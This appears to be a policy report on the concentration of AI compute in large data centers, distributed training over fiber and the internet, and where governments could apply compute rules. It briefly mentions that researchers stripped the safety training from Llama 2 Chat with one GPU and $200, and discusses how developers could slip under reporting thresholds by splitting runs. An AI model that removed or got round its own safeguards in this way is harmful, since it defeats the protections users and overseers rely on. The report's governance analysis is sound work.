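Electricity is an important reason companies put so many chips on one campus. The exchange of gradients can't fully explain it, since fast fiber can connect neighboring buildings and perhaps more distant ones. A large site needs a substation, permits, and a strong grid connection or its own power plant. Synchronous training makes power harder to supply, because thousands of chips start and stop together. During Llama 3's training, Meta saw power use swing instantly by tens of megawatts.

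The grid connection itself is a relatively small cost. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for Colossus 3, a proposed campus of up to 6 gigawatts in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). That is $0.6 billion per gigawatt at full size. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when the site had 946 MW of IT power. At these prices, the grid upgrades would add only about 2% to the cost of a site.

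Time probably matters more. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that has secured a large supply of power has good reason to use all of it before building elsewhere. To get power quickly for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

Limits on power may eventually make training less concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) extrapolated past growth and found that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, more than any existing industrial facility uses. They considered power the main constraint on further growth, ahead of chips and money, and suggested that companies might respond by dividing training among several locations.

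Other costs don't rise in proportion to the number of chips. A company has to design the network, secure the site and write software that finds faults, whether it has 20,000 chips or 200,000. It also needs specialists who can deal with rare problems. In one of Meta's runs, a faulty server corrupted 32 parameters out of two trillion, and engineers had to trace the damage back to the machine. Investigating such errors took several hours to several days.

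Better fault handling makes more chips available on a bigger cluster. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of new, initially unreliable chips where automated fault handling raised the share of available chips from 86.3% to 98.3% within months. The same improvement at a site the size of Colossus 2 would add about 177,000 H100-equivalents, more than most AI data centers have in total.

Large buyers may also get better prices or earlier deliveries from chip makers, though the terms are rarely public. Bulk buying helps explain why there are few large owners, but it does little to explain why there are few large sites, because a company can install chips from one order in many places.

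Finally, large owners can keep their chips busy. If a company wrote off the $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2 over five years, the site would cost about $20 million a day even when idle. No developer constantly needs that much capacity for one training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A company with a large site can use its chips for a big run, then return them to experiments or serving customers, or rent them out, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. A smaller company that built a cluster for a single run would have fewer ways to use it afterward.

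Few organizations can afford the hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers had roughly doubled every year since 2019, reaching about $7 billion for Colossus 1 in March 2025. Over the same period, companies' share of the computing performance in their data rose from 40% to 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The data covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but the researchers considered the distribution broadly representative.

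### The record for a single site

These pressures have led to larger and larger sites in quick succession. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the largest AI data center by compute since August 2024, along with Epoch's later figures for Colossus 2.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
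| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,110,000 |
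| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

A doubling time of seven months means growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI calculated it from only about ten uncertain data points. When it varied the data at random within plausible errors, the growth rate was mostly between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, a doubling time of roughly five to ten months. Pilz and colleagues found a doubling time of nine months for 2019 to early 2025, but they looked at the ten leading systems and used 16-bit speeds, so the difference between the two rates doesn't prove that growth has accelerated. The figure for Colossus 2 in late November is almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line.

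The trend is unlikely to continue smoothly. Epoch AI expects no site to become meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that a site the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, and that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million around the start of 2028. Construction delays could easily change these dates.

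The largest site may not be the largest training cluster, since a cluster can include more than one campus. Epoch AI says multi-campus clusters are uncommon and that companies have so far demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

### Many sites, few owners

Even the largest site holds only a small part of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle's 470,000 H100-equivalents were 2.3% of the 20 million sold worldwide, or 2.9% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. The largest site's share has changed little since. If the number in operation kept tripling each year, it would have reached about 43 million by late November 2026, and Colossus 2 would have 3.4% of them.

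Ownership is far more concentrated. The comparison below uses the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 as the total for both sites and owners.

| | Share held by the largest | Share held by the five largest |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | about 2% | about 8% |
| Owners | about 25% | about 71% |

The difference arises because large owners have many sites. Google, the largest owner, hasn't held the single-site record since September 2024. Epoch AI's database includes 13 Google sites running by the end of May 2026. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as Meta's Prometheus. Together the 13 had about 1.6 million, so most of Google's compute must have been at sites the database doesn't cover. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. It focuses on the biggest sites, so few of the missing ones are likely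 to rival those in the table of records.

The number of sites that can train a large model depends on the size of the run. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents for two and a half months, if they run at 40% of their peak speed. By the end of May 2026, more than 20 sites in Epoch AI's data had at least that many, and the five hyperscalers owned 16 of those sites. As sites grow, more of them will be able to handle a run of this size, but only a handful can support the largest runs at any given time.

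## Can one training run be spread over distant sites?

The number of sites big enough for the largest training runs matters less if a developer can spread one run over several smaller sites. There are three ways to do this, and they have different consequences for governance. One company can link its own campuses with private fiber. A developer can combine chips in data centers with different owners over the internet. Or volunteers can contribute their own machines, including home computers with a single graphics card. Developers have trained models in all three ways, but only the first has come near the scale of the leading models.

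### Several campuses of one company

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Epoch AI guesses there were two to four. Some of Google's sites are close enough together to make this fairly easy. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes three in Iowa and Nebraska that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away.

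Microsoft is attempting much longer distances. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, and GeekWire reports that a fiber network links them so they can operate as one system. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists training new models as a purpose of the connection. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network in a year, according to TechInformed, and the network serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, as saying that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." These statements describe the network's purpose but don't establish that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a leading model over the full 700 miles. The nearest public example may be a 2025 Nvidia test, which Epoch AI mentions,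 of training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI studied whether the same approach could work at a much larger scale. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, about six times the power capacity of Colossus 2, would be divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training.

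Epoch AI assumes ordinary synchronous training, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The timing works out as follows:

- With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step.
- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber.
- At two bytes each, the gradients total about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Sending them takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second.
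- A full exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, which would lengthen the run by less than 5% even if the chips did nothing in the meantime.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But fiber is cheap compared with everything else in the project. Epoch AI estimates that the network costs $410 million, the data centers around $90 billion and the server racks about $150 billion.

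The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with batches of at most 63 million. If batches couldn't usefully be larger than that, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run. The chips could do some of their calculations during the exchange, and more fiber would shorten it but wouldn't remove the 24-millisecond delay.

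Even if the plan is feasible, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them. A long-distance network adds points of failure, complicates the software, and requires permits in many places. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. But utilities are wary of committing several gigawatts to one customer, and requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to spread out mainly when they want more than about 10 gigawatts, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

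### Training with fewer exchanges

Private fiber makes it possible to exchange gradients at every step. The alternative is to exchange less often. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, does this in rounds:

1. Every site starts with a copy of the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Site *m* ends with parameters θ<sub>*m*</sub>.
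3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δ<sub>*m*</sub> = θ − θ<sub>*m*</sub>, and the sites average these changes.
4. An "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All sites start the next round from the result.

The outer optimizer uses momentum, so each update keeps some of the direction of earlier ones. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this gives much better models than simply averaging the parameters.

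Total traffic falls by a factor of *H* when sites communicate once every *H* training steps instead of at every step. For a trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, communicating at every step requires 1.6 terabits per second. Communicating every 100 steps reduces the average to 16 gigabits per second, and every 500 steps reduces it to about 3.

But DiLoCo isn't equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies drift apart during each round and the average of their changes differs from the change a single copy would have made. The original experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The loss grows with the number of sites. In a 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling laws by Charles and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, going from one copy to eight was equivalent to losing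 a third of the training compute.

If the penalty grew by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in the number of sites, it would be about 1.1 for two sites, 1.8 for 23 and 6 for 10,000. Nobody has tested this at 10,000 sites, so the last figure is very rough. Still, it suggests that DiLoCo suits a company with a few large campuses much better than a network of thousands of small participants.

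DiLoCo leaves the links idle for most of a round and then sends the whole model at once, while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, so each site applies the update a few steps late. This lowers both peak and total traffic. With the exchanged values compressed to 4 bits, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

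Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer can update a fragment when as few as one learner has reported, but it waits briefly in case others are ready. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed one catches up when it returns.

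The short wait is important. In a test with two generations of Google's TPUs running at different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7% when the syncer stopped waiting for all the learners. Adding the short wait raised it to 37.0%, and the chips were still never idle.

Decoupled DiLoCo came close to ordinary training with equal chips and no failures. Google used it to train a 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens with eight learners. The model scored 69.8% on text tasks and 58.8% on image tasks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for the ordinary version. After further training, the DiLoCo model was worse on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but much better at math (35.4% against 23.8%), so individual scores vary a lot between runs. These results don't necessarily contradict Charles and colleagues, since a 1.5-fold difference in compute could be too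 small to show up reliably on such tests.

Most of these experiments only simulated distance and failure, using thousands of chips to imitate the failures of up to 2.4 million. But *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) also reports a real long-distance run, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. Existing connections between data centers can often provide the bandwidth this run used, so the sites wouldn't need a custom network like the one in Epoch AI's study.

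The main uncertainty is whether the method works at the scale of the largest training runs. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter model took roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Google's researchers found that the method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but their benchmark comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters.

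### Data centers with different owners

Low-traffic methods also let organizations that don't own a private network train a model together. Probably the largest such run so far trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone could join, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work. At least 70 took part during the run, with up to 20 contributing in any one round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, so hobbyists with home computers couldn't take part.

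Covenant-72B combines DiLoCo's local steps with heavy compression. After 30 steps, each participant sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at 2 bits each, and saves the rest for later rounds. This makes each message about 146 times smaller. Because participants are strangers, a validator tests whether their updates reduce the model's errors on small samples of text, and chooses which to include.

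Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these figures look too low. At the stated compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues may have meant megabytes, in which case participants needed much faster connections than most homes have.

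Covenant-72B does about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scores 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but it is a few points worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, though the comparison is imprecise because the text differed in quality. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

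Another approach, pipeline parallelism over the internet, puts different layers of the model in different places, so participants don't need enough memory for the whole model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a test by the company Macrocosmos with a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older A100 GPUs in five US data centers. Compression reduced the data passed between stages by a factor of 64. While training, the system was about 65% as fast as the same chips would have been in one place. It also spent 18% of its time synchronizing copies, so its overall speed was closer to half.

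Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At that pace, processing as much text as was used to train Covenant-72B would take about five and a half years. The test shows that the software can run a model of this size, but not that it is practical for training one.

### Volunteers' machines

*Agora* (2026) describes the clearest case of training on volunteers' machines, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The organizers ran a small number of machines themselves. The model's error stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model throughout, even though machines kept failing.

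Pluralis-8B also divides the model's layers among participants and compresses the data they exchange by a factor of about 100. This approach becomes more efficient for larger models because the arithmetic grows with the square of the layers' width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

The table compares the main internet-trained models. The compute figures use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

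| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 times |
| Consilience 40B | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s from approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,000 times |
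| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 19,000 times |
| Orion-100B (test) | 48 A100s in five data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 760,000 times |

Compute alone doesn't determine a model's quality. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with much less compute.

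In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table fall short of that pace, since even the one that used the most compute, Covenant-72B, used less than twice as much as Consilience 40B.

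For training over the internet, Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, simulated proteins at up to 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 4% of Grok 4's compute. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly for their computing, and an AI training network would need a comparable way to attract that much money. Epoch AI concludes that internet-trained models are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

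### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

These methods all reduce communication during pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs less communication to begin with, because much of the work is inference, in which the model generates attempts for a program to score. Each attempt is independent, so the machines generating them don't need to communicate with each other. They download the current model and send back text, which is tiny compared with a set of gradients.

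Downloading a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, still takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating attempts with an older model, often two to five updates behind, while they download the new one, so the delay wastes little computing time.

INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect, is the main demonstration. It used attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts, which is easy to spread across sites, took about 80% of the compute, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that all scored about the same and so were useless for training. The other 20% went to calculating gradients and updating the model.

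Even so, developers may prefer a single cluster when they have access to one. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### More sites, but the same owners

Fast fiber and methods like DiLoCo weaken the claim that a large training run has to take place at one site, but they do much less to weaken the claim that only a few companies can carry one out. The data centers and racks in Epoch AI's imagined 23-site network would cost about $240 billion, and the study assumes that they work as one cluster. Microsoft owns both Fairwater sites, and Google used its own data centers for Gemini. A regulator could still ask one company about the whole run, though it would have to count the linked sites together.

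A training run spread across several owners' data centers would be harder to oversee, even with a single developer in charge. Only the developer could report the total compute used, as with the compute that Anthropic rents from several suppliers. The public examples of runs spread across owners are still small.

Open internet training runs spread ownership the most, but they still have organizers. Covenant-72B's developers chose the model's design and training data and lowered a learning rate when progress slowed, so a legal duty on developers could have applied to them. Spreading hardware over many sites could weaken rules that apply only to clusters above a certain size, but the largest models trained this way so far have used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

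## Why make rules at the data center and not elsewhere in the supply chain?

Only a few companies own enough compute for the largest training runs, so a government could regulate those runs through the companies' data centers. But it could also regulate the companies that make or sell the chips, or the AI developers. Pilz and Heim made an early case for regulating AI through data centers in 2023, to motivate their survey of the data center industry.

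### The argument for data centers

Pilz and Heim start from facts about AI development and end with a suggestion for policy:

1. AI systems need compute, and more powerful hardware has arguably been the main driver of recent progress.
2. Developers train and run large models almost exclusively in data centers.
3. Data centers are therefore a central part of the supply chain, because they provide compute to the people who use it.
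4. Measuring this compute gives outsiders a way to estimate and monitor what different actors can do.
5. Training large models is the most worrying process from a safety perspective, so governing data centers could help make AI development safe and responsible.

The first four points are mostly empirical, and the first has strong historical support. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Most of the growth came from companies buying more chips, since the compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. But some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama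 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A rule about large data centers would miss both kinds of work, even if training compute remained a good guide to the abilities of general-purpose models.

The second point holds for training the leading models, since the largest training runs over the open internet have been about a thousand times smaller. It is weaker for inference. One copy of a model may need only a few chips, so someone who steals or downloads the parameters can run it almost anywhere.

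How much the third point helps a regulator depends partly on how a law defines "providing" compute. Oracle sells compute to OpenAI, but Google mostly supplies its own AI division. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company shouldn't escape a provider's duties by calling its use internal.

Epoch AI's estimates for the leading developers show that the fourth point is true only within wide margins. They also indicate only who could carry out a large run, not who did. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can follow which companies are scaling up pre-training by tracking compute and energy, though this works less well if progress comes from other sources. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that compute shows that training took place but not what data the developer used, and better measurement wouldn't change that.

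The last point depends most on a policy judgment that governments should intervene during development rather than wait until people use the model. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. Regulators can't reliably find every copy of a model once it has spread. And a model can do damage out of proportion to the scale of its use, for example by designing a pathogen, even if only its developer uses it. These are good reasons to want information early, but knowing about a training run doesn't make the model safe. A government would still have to decide what the developer must do next.

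### Four properties, three different objects

Compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, according to Sastry and colleagues, because it has four properties:

- It is *detectable*, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of power.
- It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is *quantifiable*, because chips can be counted and have known speeds.
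- It has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which one or a few companies dominate several steps.

The researchers rate compute "high" on all four, but don't rate data, algorithms or skilled staff "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgments, but the contrast is easy to see. Two people can't use the same computing power at the same time, while anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

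However, "compute" can mean a building, a chip or an account with a cloud company, and the properties don't apply equally to each.

| | Building | Chip | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, if it is large | Difficult once sold | Only by the provider |
| Excludable | Crudely, by cutting power or access | At the sale; after that, the holder decides | Precisely, one customer at a time |
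| Quantifiable | Roughly, from its power | Precisely, from its specifications | Well, from the chip-hours billed |
| Concentrated supply | Moderately | Very | Few large providers, many customers |

Detectability applies mainly to large buildings. A single AI chip is small and isn't radioactive, so customs officers can't find it with the detectors they use for nuclear material. The supply chain is concentrated mainly in chip production, where TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced chips and relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Excludability is most useful when applied to individual accounts, because a cloud company can cut off one customer and continue to serve the rest. Cutting the power to a building stops everyone's work, including work unrelated to AI.

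At a data center, the operator, hardware owner and cloud provider can together link a visible building to a known number of chips and a named customer. But at a site like the one in Abilene, no single company has all of this information, so a regulator would have to collect it from several.

Even where compute can be measured in principle, a rule works only if companies can't easily falsify the measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes existing policies for assuming, without demonstrating, that the necessary technical controls are feasible.

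### Six places to apply a rule

The table compares the points where a government could intervene. Here, "data center" means the company that runs the building, and "cloud service" means the company that sells access to the chips.

| Point | How many actors | When a rule can take effect | What the actor can see | What the actor can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | One dominant company, TSMC | Long before training | Number and type of chips made | Production |
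| Chip seller | Five main designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | At the sale | Buyer and quantity | A delivery |
| Data center | 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW in 2023; over 20 with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 | During construction and operation | Power use and physical access | Power to a building, or entry to it |
| Cloud service | Five hyperscalers with 71% of AI compute, plus specialist clouds | From the contract to the end of the run | Customer, chips and hours | One customer's access |
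| Developer | Five to ten leading firms in the US | Before, during and after training | The whole run, including its data and purpose | The run and the release |
| Released model | Three or four above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in March 2024; a forecast of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | After training | Behavior and test scores | Access through the developer's service, but not downloaded copies |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the estimate of five to ten developers. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the 2024 model count, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the forecast.

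Rules on chip factories and sellers take effect earliest in the supply chain and involve the fewest companies, but those companies know the least about how anyone will use the chips. Rules at this stage are therefore suitable as broad measures, such as export controls that keep chips out of a whole country, but regulators can't use them to treat two customers of the same cloud company differently.

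The main reasons to regulate data centers rather than developers are that compute providers physically control the hardware and that many of them are separate companies from the developers who use it. Having fewer companies to regulate isn't a good reason, since there are about as many leading US developers as hyperscalers.

### One rule applied at each point

Suppose a law requires a report on every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. With chips running at 40% of peak speed, a run of that size takes about 35 million H100-hours. A company could complete it with 16,000 H100-equivalents in 90 days, or with all of Colossus 2 in one day.

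TSMC couldn't comply with this rule because it doesn't know what happens to the chips. It could report how many it made for each designer, which would help a regulator notice chips that no owner had declared. But the regulator couldn't learn about any particular run from a production total, because the 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 1,250 of these 90-day runs at once.

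Nvidia could report every buyer of more than 16,000 H100-equivalents. The list would be short but would cover a lot of hardware, since four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Epoch AI. It would include Oracle and Microsoft but wouldn't show that OpenAI uses their chips. It would also leave out Google's TPUs, which make up most of the compute owned by Google, the largest owner. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader alternative, an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip. The registry would show who owned the chips, but a regulator would need another source to find out who was renting them.

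Power capacity, which a building's operator could report, is a poor way to find training runs of this size. The 16,000 H100-equivalents would need about 23 MW of IT power with actual H100s, but only around 5 MW with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. Hundreds of data centers were larger than that in 2023, and most of them had no large AI cluster. Power capacity is more useful for finding the few sites that could support a run 100 times larger.

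A cloud provider is the first company in the chain that could link the compute to the developer using it. It could add up each customer's chip-hours and report anyone who passed 35 million. This would produce many false alarms, because a customer running 4,000 H100-equivalents around the clock would reach that total in a year even if it used them only to answer chatbot questions. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably distinguish training from inference using technical data they can already access, which would make the reports much more useful.

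The provider could also miss a run that was split among several companies. If a developer rented 10,000 H100-equivalents from each of three companies for 90 days, each provider would count about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. None would file a report, although the total would be nearly twice the threshold. The three sites wouldn't need fast links if the developer used them in turn, for example by doing pre-training at one and reinforcement learning at another.

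The developer could report the total compute before the run began, but it would need to know what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count work twice if a failed run restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the boundary between training and inference also becomes unclear. Epoch AI finds that rules often leave out the compute for artificial data and for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the narrowest definition it could defend. A cloud provider's chip-hours include all of this work, so they can at least set an upper limit on the total.

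After a model's release, outsiders can try to check whether its developer should have filed a report. To find models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI has looked for models that score at least as high on benchmarks as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that amount. This method can identify candidates, but an efficient developer may get the same scores with less compute. The method also misses models that a company keeps for internal use, and any warning comes too late to affect the training.

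### Should the rules apply to developers instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers at the company level. A developer's duties might begin when its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount, regardless of the size of its individual training runs. They compare this to US regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

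They argue partly that a threshold for each model covers the wrong models. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that worked through problems at length before answering. It outperformed many leading models in math and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A fixed threshold can also become too broad as more developers cross it, as the forecasts for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP suggest. Some risks also concern the company as a whole rather than any one model. For instance, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or a rival might steal a research method.

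Only developers can test a model during training, change it or decide not to release it, which is a strong reason to put the main safety duties on them. US states have begun to take this approach. Three have passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

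But a regulator also needs to know whether developers are telling the truth. Heim and colleagues argue that developers' own reports may become less reliable as their incentives to hide results grow. They propose that compute providers check who their customers are, keep records and sometimes refuse service, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They intend these duties to complement those on developers, not replace them.

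The compute provider's report is an independent second source only when the developer rents its compute from another company. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, had about 48% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five large developers at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had the rest, and for most of it the provider's report would come from the developer's own corporate group.

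For these companies, the nearest independent record may be further up the supply chain. Nvidia knows how many GPUs it has sold to Meta, and Broadcom and TSMC know how many TPUs they have helped make for Google. A regulator could use their records to detect that a company had understated its capacity, but not to confirm what it had trained. That would require inspections or some technical check on the chips' work.

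Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could make data center records more useful. If a developer's duties depended on its total annual compute, the regulator could add up the bills from the developer's cloud providers without deciding which chip-hours belonged to which model. Splitting the work among three cloud companies would no longer help the developer avoid the rule, as long as all three reported.

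### Limits on the scope of compute rules

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute rules could also do harm by exposing private data or trade secrets and giving governments too much control over an important resource. A regulator with details of every major training run would also be an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues recommend five limits on how governments use such rules.

The first is to leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI, which would exempt almost everyone. The researchers estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They calculate that renting enough compute for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024. But they based that figure on GPT-4's training compute, which is only a fifth of the threshold. At the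 same prices, a run at the threshold would cost more than $500 million. Either amount is far more than a university laboratory could afford. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly notes that defining frontier AI by training compute automatically exempts smaller developers.

Exempting projects below a general compute threshold also exempts small specialized models like AlphaFold 2 and changes to existing models that require little compute, both of which can pose risks. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover them would affect many harmless projects, so governments would need other rules for these risks.

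A second limit is to collect as little information as possible. Identity checks could apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute, and could use records that providers already have, such as the number and type of chips. In the future, a technical system might let a regulator check whether a run complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it.

Sastry and colleagues would also reserve compute controls for harms that have to be prevented because no company could pay for the damage afterward. A catastrophe caused by an AI-designed pathogen might qualify, but most misuse of ordinary AI products wouldn't. They recommend writing legal safeguards into the rules, including limits on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistleblowers and a right to challenge decisions in court.

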